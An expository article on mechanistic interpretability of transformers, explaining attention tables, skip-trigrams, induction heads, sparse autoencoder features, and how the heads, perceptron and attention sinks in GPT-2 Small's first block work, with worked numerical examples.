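The matrix in brackets is the query-key table. It has one entry for every pair of tokens, and a high entry means that when the first token is the current one, it attends strongly to the second.

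At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every possible next token, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Substituting the earlier equations gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_UW_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\big(W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E\big)\,t_j.$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction. It can only represent which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The matrix in brackets is head $h$'s output-value table, whose entries give how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another.

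With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but they cannot all vary independently because the head's four matrices contain fewer than 200,000 weights. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) limits the rank of each table to the size of the head's queries or values, which is 64 here. Each row of a table is therefore a combination of at most 64 shared patterns.

### Skip-trigrams and the errors they cause

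Together, the two tables link an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram because any number of other tokens can come between the first two. One example they found is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

Suppose we want a head to help complete "keep it in mind" and "keep it at bay". In its query-key table, both "in" and "at" give "keep" a score of 3 and everything else a score of 0. After "keep it in", the attention to "keep" is $e^3/(e^3+1+1) = 0.91$. In the output-value table, "keep" has an entry of 2 for both "mind" and "bay", so the head adds 0.91 × 2 = 1.82 to the logit of each. The direct path adds 1 to the logit of "mind" after "in" and 1 to the logit of "bay" after "at".

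| Text so far | Next token | Direct path | Head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep it in | mind | 1 | 1.82 | 2.82 |
| keep it in | bay | 0 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| keep it at | mind | 0 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| keep it at | bay | 1 | 1.82 | 2.82 |

A head that makes "keep it in mind" and "keep it at bay" more likely also makes "keep it in bay" and "keep it at mind" more likely. Changing the head's weights doesn't fix this. Attending to "keep" changes the gap between the logits for "mind" and "bay" by $A\,(M_{\text{mind}} - M_{\text{bay}})$, where $A$ is the attention weight on "keep" and $M_{\text{mind}}$ and $M_{\text{bay}}$ are the output-value entries for "keep". The preposition affects only $A$, which is always positive, so it cannot reverse the sign of this change. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' tables.

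A second head would solve the problem, with one head handling "in" and the other "at". But a word like "keep" begins many phrases. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* notes that when more skip-trigrams share an earlier token than there are heads, the model may spread them over several heads in superposition.

The tables also don't determine the size of a skip-trigram's effect, because the softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in the context. If 20 unrelated words with a score of 0 come before "keep it in", the attention to "keep" drops to 0.48 and the head adds only 0.95 to each logit. A second "keep" in the original phrase raises the head's contribution only from 1.82 to 1.91. One also can't compare query-key scores between different current tokens, since adding the same amount to all the scores for "in" leaves its attention unchanged.

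### How much the heads copy

Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. When a head attended to a token, it raised the probability that the same token would come next, and the query-key table limited this to places where that token was plausible. Some heads could also copy a word that the tokenizer splits differently depending on whether a space precedes it. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". These heads attended from "R" back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

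To measure copying without searching billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the output-value table. If $Mv = \lambda v$ with a positive $\lambda$, then attending to the mixture of tokens $v$ raises the logits of the same mixture. Here are three tables for a vocabulary of two tokens:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}4&-5\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

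In the first table, each token raises itself most, and the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. In the second table, each token raises only the other, and the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Random tables have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied significantly, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables.

The third table shows why the measure isn't proof. Its eigenvalues, 2.62 and 0.38, are both positive, yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1. A matrix's eigenvalues always add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

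Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database. They can look up any entry and tell what it does, but there are far too many entries for a person to keep in mind.

### Why induction takes two layers

Induction means finding the previous occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that came after it. For example, the name "Dursley" appears several times in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so "urs" is a good guess after a later "D".

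A first-layer head cannot do this in general. Its key at "urs" depends only on that token and its position, not on the "D" before it. The head can learn that "urs" often follows "D", but that doesn't help with pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can copy each token's identity into the next position. The vector at "urs" then also contains "D", and a second-layer head at the new "D" can search for it, attend to "urs" and copy it. Elhage and colleagues found heads that did this in their two-layer models. The heads still worked when the researchers repeated a sequence of random tokens, for which ordinary word statistics are useless. (In a later correction, they reported that two of the heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.)

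A second-layer head's attention therefore depends on more than a pair of tokens. For larger models, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) instead explains attention in terms of pairs of features. Progress is still at an early stage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a small language model's attention weights into simpler parts, concludes that it has "barely scratched the surface" of that model's attention.

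*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer model can do induction only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the text. The proof uses a game in which Alice has a list of $k$ bits and Bob has the position of one of them. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position. Since Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, she has to send at least $k$ bits.

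The players can turn this game into an induction task. They write a text that alternates between Bob's tokens and Alice's bits, with a "?" before the bit that Bob wants, a 0 before every other bit and another "?" at the end. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the text is

$$0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;?\;\;1\;\;?$$

and induction gives the right answer, 1. A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all the tokens. Alice can work out her tokens' share of it alone and send Bob the result, which for each head consists of one vector and one total weight. For $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits per number, the message has about $hmp$ bits. So $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$, and therefore to the length of the text.

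In a two-layer model, Alice cannot work out her share alone, because the first layer mixes Bob's tokens into the vectors at her positions. Such a model can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and its precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same game to show that a one-layer model must grow in proportion to the number of arrows in a diagram to find where the arrow from a given point leads. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists recognising correctly nested brackets as another task that a single layer of fixed size cannot do.

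The theorem barely constrains models as small as those of Elhage and colleagues. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is about 147,000, far more than the maximum of 2,048 tokens in their texts. At that scale, the evidence comes from experiments. Sanford and colleagues note that Bietti and others struggled to train one-layer models on induction but succeeded with two layers.

A single layer can still handle some tasks that seem to need more layers. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a one-layer model with two heads and no perceptron learned a fixed-template version of indirect object identification, a well-known test in which a model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

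### Adding a perceptron

In a full transformer block, a perceptron follows the attention step. Elhage and colleagues show that in a one-layer model, one can also write the weighted sums of its units in terms of tokens:

$$z_i = W_IW_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\big(W_IW_O^hW_V^hW_E\big)\,t_j,$$

where $W_I$ contains the perceptron's input weights. Each unit has one list of weights for the current token and another for the tokens that each head attends to.

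Such a unit can correct the error with "keep". Suppose it gets 1 from "in" as the current token and 0.91 from "keep" through attention, and has a bias of −1. It then outputs 0.91 after "keep it in", and 0 after "keep it at" or after "in" without "keep". It can therefore make "mind" more likely after "keep it in" without changing the predictions after "keep it at".

Real units are harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units on 100 billion tokens of text. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

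Superposition is one likely reason, but Bricken and colleagues also found mixed units in models that they had forced to use only one unit at a time, where superposition is impossible. They explain this with an example of four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token, and a single unit that is either on or off. If the unit switches on for only one context, the model can predict the next token with certainty there but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 = 0.82$. If it switches on for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens and the loss is only $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so training to predict the next token favors the mixed unit.

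The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the 512 units, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens, but for 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single unit responds to Arabic script as the feature does, and 27 units contribute substantially to it. The feature doesn't respond to some examples of the Arabic prefix "al-", but another feature responds to exactly those.

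Of three other features, one responds to DNA sequences, one to Hebrew and one to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. To see whether the features were specific to one network, the researchers trained a second network from a different random start and looked in it for the closest match to each feature.

| Feature | Correlation with a simple test for the context | Correlation with the closest feature in the second network |
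|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The figure for base64 is low mostly because the test also accepts other strings, such as hexadecimal numbers. Bricken and colleagues chose these four features because they are easy to check. Across all the features, the median correlation with the closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for units.

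One researcher rated features and units without knowing which were which, using examples from the full range of activity. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for units. When the team shuffled the network's weights and trained a new autoencoder, many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The interpretable features therefore depend on what the network learned as well as on the text.

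The features' effects on the model's output provide a separate check, because they aren't used to train the autoencoder. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Replacing the units' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the perceptron's contribution to reducing the loss, and an autoencoder with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. These figures include features that nobody has explained, so they don't measure how much of the perceptron people understand.

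The number of base64 features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for all base64 text, while one with 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit feature gave other digits much lower logits than the letter feature did. This makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token.

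### Weights calculated from word statistics

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses only the training text to calculate what a model's weights should be early in training. The model has attention layers but no perceptrons, and its vectors have one entry for every word in the vocabulary. One matrix replaces $W_Q^\top W_K$, another replaces $W_OW_V$, and an output matrix produces the logits. All the weights start at or very near zero, and every training step uses the whole dataset.

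With all weights at zero, the model gives each of the $|V|$ words the same probability, $1/|V|$. The first step changes only the output matrix, because zeros elsewhere block the other gradients. With learning rate $\eta$, the entry from word $i$ to word $j$ becomes $\eta\bar B_{ij}$, where

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\Big(P(j\mid i) - \frac{1}{|V|}\Big).$$

Here $P(i)$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $P(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes right after it. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, "red" makes up 10% of the text, and "ball" follows "red" half the time. The entry for "red" followed by "ball" is then 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.025. For a word that never follows "red", the entry is −0.025.

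The value matrix starts to change at the second step, once the output matrix is no longer zero, and the query-key matrix follows at the third. After $s$ steps, the output matrix is close to $s\eta\bar B$ and the value matrix is close to

$$\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\,\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top,$$

where $\bar\Phi$ measures how often each word appears anywhere earlier in the text than another. In a collection of simple children's stories, it links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The formula for the query-key matrix also uses $\bar B^\top\bar B$, which links words that come after similar words, such as "happy" and "sad". The result is that each word attends to earlier words that help to predict what comes next.

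The theorem covers only the very start of training. For the three-layer model trained on these stories, with texts of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005, it covers five steps. The formulas stayed accurate for much longer, and the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998 over 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the level of random guessing among the 3,000 words, to 5.35.

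To see which weights mattered, Im and colleagues removed the predicted part from one matrix at a time. The loss rose to 8.29 when they did this to the output matrix, and to between 6.19 and 6.53 when they did it to the value matrix of a single layer. It never exceeded 5.36 when they did it to a query-key matrix. The formula predicts well where the heads attend, but the model's predictions at that stage barely depend on where they attend.

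The researchers also tested Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer language model that includes perceptrons. Its developers published copies saved throughout training. The model's weights don't have one entry per word, so the researchers made a less direct comparison. They fed in each token on its own and checked whether the model's patterns of similarity between tokens matched the predicted ones. Early in training, the token vectors matched closely at every layer, and so did the attention weights at every layer except the first. The first layer's token vectors matched much less well without the perceptron's output. As training continued, the model moved away from the formulas, beginning with the early layers.

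The mismatch in the first layer may be partly due to the method, which averaged the query-key products of all the heads and could hide a match in individual heads. The researchers examined separate heads only in layers 2, 13 and 24. The heads in layer 2 came to match the formula later in training than those in the deeper layers.

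## The first block of GPT-2

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and interpretability researchers have often studied its smallest version, GPT-2 Small. It has 124 million weights and 12 blocks. Each block has 12 attention heads followed by a perceptron with 3,072 units, and the residual stream has 768 numbers per token.

In the first block, as in the one-layer models, attention scores depend only on pairs of tokens and their positions. The tables for those models left out positions and layer normalisation, but GPT-2 has both. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) included both in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* and still worked out much of what the heads do from the weights alone.

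### Position embeddings and layer normalisation

Apart from the rule that a token cannot see later ones, attention ignores word order. GPT-2 therefore has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, called a position embedding, and adds it to the token's embedding:

$$x_i = e_i + p_i.$$

*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the position embeddings have a surprisingly simple structure. Plotted against position, the coordinates with the largest values form either nearly straight lines or waves that repeat every 512 positions, half the maximum length. Keeping only 60 of the 768 coordinates left the model's loss almost unchanged. The most important coordinates, about 50 of them, also hold very little information about tokens. Some individual coordinates are therefore meaningful in this model, which need not be true of embeddings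 in general.

Before the attention step, layer normalisation rescales each vector:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma\circ\frac{x-\bar x}{\sigma(x)} + \beta.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average of the vector's entries, $\sigma(x)$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned lists of numbers. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0 everywhere, the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The vector (2, 6, 10, 14) gives the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall size.

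Subtracting the average and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear operations, so Kamoda and colleagues merge them into the attention weights that follow. They merge $\beta$ into the biases. Only the division by $\sigma(x)$ remains, and it makes the token and position terms depend on each other because $\sigma$ is computed from the sum of the two embeddings.

### Splitting an attention score into six terms

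GPT-2's queries and keys have biases, so the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Qx_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_Kx_j + b_K).$$

Multiplying this out gives four products. The two that contain $b_K$ have the same value for every $j$, and the softmax ignores anything that raises all the scores equally. The key bias therefore has no effect at all. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $c = W_K^\top b_Q$, what remains is

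$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j + c^\top x_j.$$

The first part compares the current vector with the earlier one. The second depends only on the earlier vector, so it makes some tokens or positions attractive whatever the current token is. Substituting $x_i = (e_i+p_i)/\sigma_i$ gives six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top Me_j + p_i^\top Mp_j + p_i^\top Me_j + e_i^\top Mp_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{c^\top e_j + c^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

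| Term | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| $e_i^\top Me_j$ | Current token and earlier token |
| $p_i^\top Mp_j$ | Current position and earlier position |
| $p_i^\top Me_j$ | Current position and earlier token |
| $e_i^\top Mp_j$ | Current token and earlier position |
| $c^\top e_j$ | Earlier token alone |
| $c^\top p_j$ | Earlier position alone |

Kamoda and colleagues removed one term at a time from the scores of heads 1 and 7 (heads, like blocks, are numbered from zero) and measured how much the attention weights changed. The two mixed terms in the third and fourth rows had the least effect, and the other four all had a sizeable effect.

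*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* reports a pattern in the mixed terms. In most heads, a current token near the start of the text favours common earlier tokens, and one near the end favours rare ones. The only explanation it offers is a guess that the pattern reflects the training data.

### Why the heads prefer nearby tokens

In most heads, the last term in the table rises steadily with the position $j$. Because the model masks everything after the current token, the term is always highest for the most recent tokens it can see. The term therefore favours recent tokens without comparing positions.

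The position-with-position term also favors nearby tokens overall, but it fluctuates more. For head 0 at position 500, it scores one group of distant tokens about 3 points higher than the nearest ones, but the linear trend from the bias scores them more than 20 points lower. The fluctuations therefore have almost no effect after the softmax.

The slope of the line determines how far back a head attends. If the score falls by 0.5 with each token of distance, an earlier token whose content adds 4 to its score loses that advantage once it is eight positions back. Heads 3 and 7 have the steepest lines, followed by head 4. These heads also depend on exact positions more than most. When neighbouring positions received the same averaged embedding, the attention of heads 4 and 7 changed noticeably, while that of most other heads looked about the same.

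Kamoda and colleagues compared the predicted preference with actual attention on web pages, with position 500 as the current position. Head 7 attended mainly to the nearest tokens, as the position terms predicted. Head 1 attended mainly to the current token, which the position terms did not predict. In that head, the token-with-token term ranges from −47 to 127 and is highest for identical tokens, so it outweighs the position terms.

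Layer normalisation makes the first position an exception, because its embedding has an unusually large variance. If the first position and an ordinary one both have a raw score of −20, dividing by a standard deviation of 1 leaves the ordinary one at −20, while dividing by 5 raises the first one to −4. The first token can therefore attract attention in a short text, until the scores of nearby tokens rise above its own.

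The last position's embedding is also odd because it has very little variance, which Kamoda and colleagues attribute to a lack of training. The gradient argument for empty board squares supports this explanation. The last position can affect only the prediction of the 1,025th token, which GPT-2 never has to make, so that position's embedding gets no gradient.

### Which heads favour common word pairs

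If attention depended only on position, "iens" would attend to whatever token comes just before it. To join the pieces of "sapiens", a head should also attend more to " sap" (the leading space is part of the token) than to an unrelated token. Researchers call this joining detokenization.

The token-with-token term shows such preferences directly. In head 7, when the current token is "iens", the two highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary of 50,257 are " sap" and "Al", as in "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael", in that order. In head 4, "Liber" scores highest for "tarian".

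Kamoda and colleagues tested this across the vocabulary by comparing the scores with counts of neighbouring pairs in a large collection of web pages. They used the AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a token that precedes the current one in the text scores higher than a random token. Each pair is weighted by its frequency, and an AUROC of 0.5 means no preference.

Suppose 60% of the occurrences of "iens" follow " sap" and 40% follow "Al", and four other tokens never precede it. If " sap" outscores all four and "Al" outscores three of them, the AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. The average AUROC over all current tokens was 0.88 for head 7 and only 0.40 for head 1. A head that attends to copies of the current token should score poorly, because words seldom follow themselves.

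The measure has two weaknesses as a test of word joining. It rewards any common pair, even one like "of the" that doesn't need joining. It also uses only one of the six terms, which another term can cancel. According to *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, the token-with-token term of head 7 gives " in" a high score whatever the current token is, 15.2 on average. The bias term more than reverses such general preferences in this head. Part of head 7's 0.88 may therefore come from a preference for common tokens that is absent from the complete score.

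Something must also prevent the joining when the current token is already a whole word, but Kamoda and colleagues do not establish how that happens.

### Three views of the same twelve heads

Another LessWrong analysis, *Positional Kernels of Attention Heads*, starts from position instead of word pairs. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding a position part and a content part to a score is the same as multiplying two factors. For a fixed current token, the attention to position $j$ is approximately

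$$A_j = \frac{\pi_j\,f(t_j)}{\sum_l \pi_l\,f(t_l)},$$

where $f(t_j)$ depends on the earlier token $t_j$ and $\pi_j$ on its position. The list of all the $\pi_j$, scaled to add up to 1, is the head's positional kernel. It is the attention the head would pay if every token in the text were the same.

The heads in the first block have three kinds of kernel. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend back about five tokens, heads 5 and 11 spread their attention almost evenly over the whole text, and the attention of the remaining heads fades slowly with distance. The kernels change little with the current token, so it is reasonable to describe each head by a single kernel.

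The table lists the resulting roles alongside the AUROC values and the roles that the other LessWrong author assigned, also from the weights but without using earlier research.

| Head | AUROC | *Positional Kernels of Attention Heads* | *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | Joins neighbours | Completes words |
| 11 | 0.81 | No role given | Perhaps context |
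| 6 | 0.79 | Context | Completes names and code |
| 0 | 0.73 | Context | Context |
| 4 | 0.69 | Joins neighbours | Completes words |
| 3 | 0.63 | Joins neighbours | Completes words |
| 10 | 0.62 | Context, nearby copies | Same token |
| 2 | 0.55 | Context | Context |
| 8 | 0.44 | Context | Context |
| 1 | 0.40 | Nearby copies | Same token |
| 9 | 0.40 | Context | Unclear |
| 5 | 0.29 | Copies anywhere | Same token |

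All three analyses classify head 7 as a word-joining head, and the two LessWrong analyses add heads 3 and 4. They also describe heads 1 and 5 as looking for earlier copies of the current token. Heads 1 and 5 have two of the three lowest AUROC values.

Heads 6 and 11 are harder to classify. Both favour common pairs more than heads 3 and 4 do, but neither has a short kernel. The AUROC ignores position, so a head can score well even if it would attend to " sap" as strongly from hundreds of tokens away as from the next position. Head 11 seems to do this. The second post reports less structure in it than in any other head, and offers the guess that it looks for context in texts about games, fiction and technology.

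The descriptions of head 6 may be compatible. The same author noticed that it attends to the beginnings of foreign names and to matching pieces of code, which can be far apart. A head that does this with a reach of 50 tokens would also respond to the distinctive words of a passage, as a context head does.

The remaining disagreements are about heads 9 and 10. Head 10 attends to copies of the current token, except that for a pronoun it attends to the person the pronoun refers to. If there is no copy, it spreads its attention widely, so it can also serve as a context head. Head 9 avoids copies. When all 50,257 tokens are ranked by how strongly it attends to them, the current token comes 49,125th on average, and the head attends more to words that are related but not too similar. One suggestion, which is only a guess, is that it measures how broad the topic is, for example whether a text that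 mentions Winnipeg also mentions places far from Canada.

The copy-finding heads seem at first to have nothing to add, since the current position already contains the token they find. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* explains what they contribute. If all of a head's attention goes to copies of one token $t$, with weights $A_j$ that add up to 1, the average vector it reads is proportional to

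$$e_t + \sum_j A_j\,p_j.$$

The first part is the token's embedding again, and the second is an average of the embeddings of the positions where the token appeared. If the only copies are at positions 500 and 480, with equal weights, the second part is the average of those two position embeddings. If the token is new, it is the embedding of position 500 alone. Units in the block's perceptron can use this difference to detect a repetition.

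### A fading average of about 50 tokens

The six context heads, 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, have such similar kernels that one can treat them as a single large head. Write $Z_h$ for the denominator of head $h$'s softmax. If it stays roughly constant, the combined output is

$$\sum_j \pi_j\,r(t_j),\qquad r(t) = \sum_h \frac{f_h(t)}{Z_h}\,W_O^hW_V^h\,e_t.$$

The vector $r(t)$ is fixed for each token, like a second embedding. The heads add up these vectors with weights that fade exponentially over about 50 tokens. Word order affects the sum only through this fading. The first block's information about the language, topic or mood of a passage must therefore come mostly from which tokens appeared recently.

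When a perceptron unit takes this average as input, each token contributes a fixed amount multiplied by its weight in the average. Suppose " colour" contributes 6 to a unit for British spelling, and the weight of a token $d$ positions back is $0.05 \times 0.95^d$. Five tokens after the word, it adds 0.23 to the unit's weighted sum, and after 50 tokens it adds 0.02. One British spelling is weak evidence, but several in a row add up, while American spellings reduce the sum. This resembles naive Bayes classification, in which each word counts as evidence for or against a category.

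Multiplying a unit's input weights by $r(t)$ gives the contribution of each token in the vocabulary to that unit. *Positional Kernels of Attention Heads* did this for all 3,072 units and kept the roughly 100 for which at least one token contributed more than 5. For the vast majority of these, the top tokens belonged to a recognisable topic, language or sentiment. Some units respond to cooking or medieval history. Unit 1121 gets about +1 from opening brackets and −1 from closing ones, so its value shows roughly whether a bracket is still open.

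Unit 704 distinguishes British, Australian and similar English from American English. Its strongest examples in real text are price lists full of pound signs, so some automated labelling methods had described it as a unit for money. The token contributions show that this label is wrong, since spellings like "favour" and "centre" rank high and "favor" and "center" rank low. Looking only at the strongest examples misses this negative half.

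The predictions are rough. For unit 1710, which responds to religious text, the calculated value rose and fell with the real one through a passage but was off by about 0.5 either way at individual tokens. It usually predicted correctly whether the unit would be active. That is accurate enough to find out what a unit detects, but may not be enough to explain later layers if they depend on exact values.

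### Why the weights are not enough

The formula for $r(t)$ contains the denominators $Z_h$, and no table of weights supplies them. A denominator is a sum over the text:

$$Z = \sum_j \pi_j\,f(t_j).$$

If the tokens were independent draws from some distribution, its variance would be

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Var}(f)\sum_j\pi_j^2.$$

For a head that attends evenly to $m$ tokens, the last sum is $1/m$. The standard deviation of $Z$ is then 45% of $f$'s when $m = 5$ and 14% when $m = 50$. Because a context head averages over many tokens, its denominator is fairly stable within one kind of text, while a word-joining head's denominator varies widely from token to token.

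The analysis measured the denominators' stable values on one ordinary text, with " the" as the current token throughout, and then kept them fixed. For ordinary prose, the estimated error was at most 25% for the worst heads, 6 and 8, which respond to how many keywords a passage contains. The error was considerably smaller for the other context heads. The units found this way respond to many subjects unrelated to the calibration text, so the choice of text did not determine the results.

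The start of a document is another exception. A special marker there has such a high content score that it takes much of the attention, which weakens the context heads for about the first 50 tokens.

Using " the" for every current token is a further approximation, and probably a larger source of error for individual units. It works for these heads because they depend little on the current token, but it would make no sense for heads 3, 4 and 7.

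### The perceptron as an extension of the embedding

The first block's perceptron has a large effect on GPT-2's output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. Knocking out the first perceptron made the logit of the wrong name higher than that of the right one, while knocking out any other single perceptron had little effect on the difference between the two. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that the first and tenth perceptrons were highly important for continuing sequences such as "1 2 3", and suggested that the first acts as a "further embedding".

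On this view, later layers get a token's identity mainly from the perceptron's output, not from the original embedding. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested this by subtracting the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first perceptron. The loss across 3,000 web documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The perceptron's output must therefore contain the information about the token that the rest of the model needs.

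GPT-2 probably needs this second embedding because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. If the original embedding passed straight to the output, the logits would be $W_E^\top W_Ee_{\text{one-hot}}$, where $e_{\text{one-hot}}$ is the one-hot vector of the current token. The matrix $W_E^\top W_E$ is symmetric, so "Obama" would get the same logit after "Barack" as "Barack" would after "Obama". The model would also tend to predict the current token again. A perceptron can break the symmetry and give the token a new vector that doesn't point in the direction of its original embedding.

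The logit lens shows this happening by applying the final readout to the residual stream after every block. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks, the readout after the first block already resembles the model's final prediction more than it resembles the input. The current token often drops to a rank in the hundreds or thousands. In BERT, by contrast, "ashamed" remained recognisable through most of the layers.

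The readout shows only information expressed in the coordinates of the output, so a low rank does not mean the model has lost the token. GPT-2 can still copy a rare word such as "plasma" many tokens later. The jump also looks much smaller when one measures the distance from the input instead of from the final prediction.

The ablations are weaker evidence for the "further embedding" than the subtraction test is, because they show only that the model depends on the first perceptron. In the study of indirect objects, removing all the later perceptrons did about as much damage as removing the first alone, so the later ones matter too, at least together.

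The perceptron uses context as well as rewriting tokens, because its input includes the output of the attention heads. The units for British spelling and religious text, for example, depend on dozens of earlier words. *Copy Suppression* switches off attention when it calculates its "effective embedding", so the result leaves out the effect of earlier words.

### How the first position comes to attract attention

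In later blocks, GPT-2's heads give much of their attention to the first token, even when it is irrelevant to the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced it to the first perceptron and the embedding of the first position.

They define an "effective positional encoding" for each position, which adds the perceptron's response to the position embedding itself:

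$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}(p_i).$$

For the first position, three of this vector's 768 coordinates are more than 15 standard deviations from the average. Like the heads of the first block, the later heads have a term $c^\top x_j$ in their scores, and their $c$ is large at the same three coordinates. This term raises the score of the first position for every current token.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each link on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They measured how strongly tokens in the second half of each text attended to the first position, in all blocks except the first three and the last.

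| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Give the first position the second one's embedding | 0.017 |
| Swap the effective encodings of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Swap the original position directions instead | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Remove all perceptrons | 0.283 |
| Block the three coordinates in the key weights | 0.367 |
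| Block three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the position, not on the word there. The first swap also moves the sink, as expected if the later heads respond to the effective encoding.

The second swap is a less decisive control than it looks, because the size of each swap's edit to the perceptron's output depends on how much of that output lies along the chosen direction. If little of it lies along the original position embedding, the second swap changes little and the sink would survive anyway.

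About half of the attention also remains without any perceptrons, and some of the drop may come from later ones, since this test removed them all. The account therefore explains much but not all of the sink in GPT-2 Small. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models have sinks without query biases, without perceptrons or without position embeddings, so those models must produce them in some other way.

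### Reading later features through the embedding

Multiplying input weights by token embeddings can also help interpret layers beyond the first. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) proposes WeightLens, a method for interpreting features found by transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a perceptron's output from its input, instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream.

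WeightLens multiplies a feature's encoder vector by every token's embedding and keeps the tokens with exceptionally high scores (in GPT-2, the threshold is four standard deviations). It then multiplies the same encoder vector by the decoder vectors of earlier features. If an earlier feature has an exceptionally strong connection, its tokens become candidates too, so labels pass from the first layer to later ones.

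Finally, the method runs the model on each candidate and discards any token that doesn't activate the feature. This step is needed because large weights can be accidental. If the scores followed a bell curve, then for each feature one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would exceed the threshold by chance. So this method also requires running the model, but it doesn't require a collection of texts.

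| Model | Features with a confirmed token description |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% |

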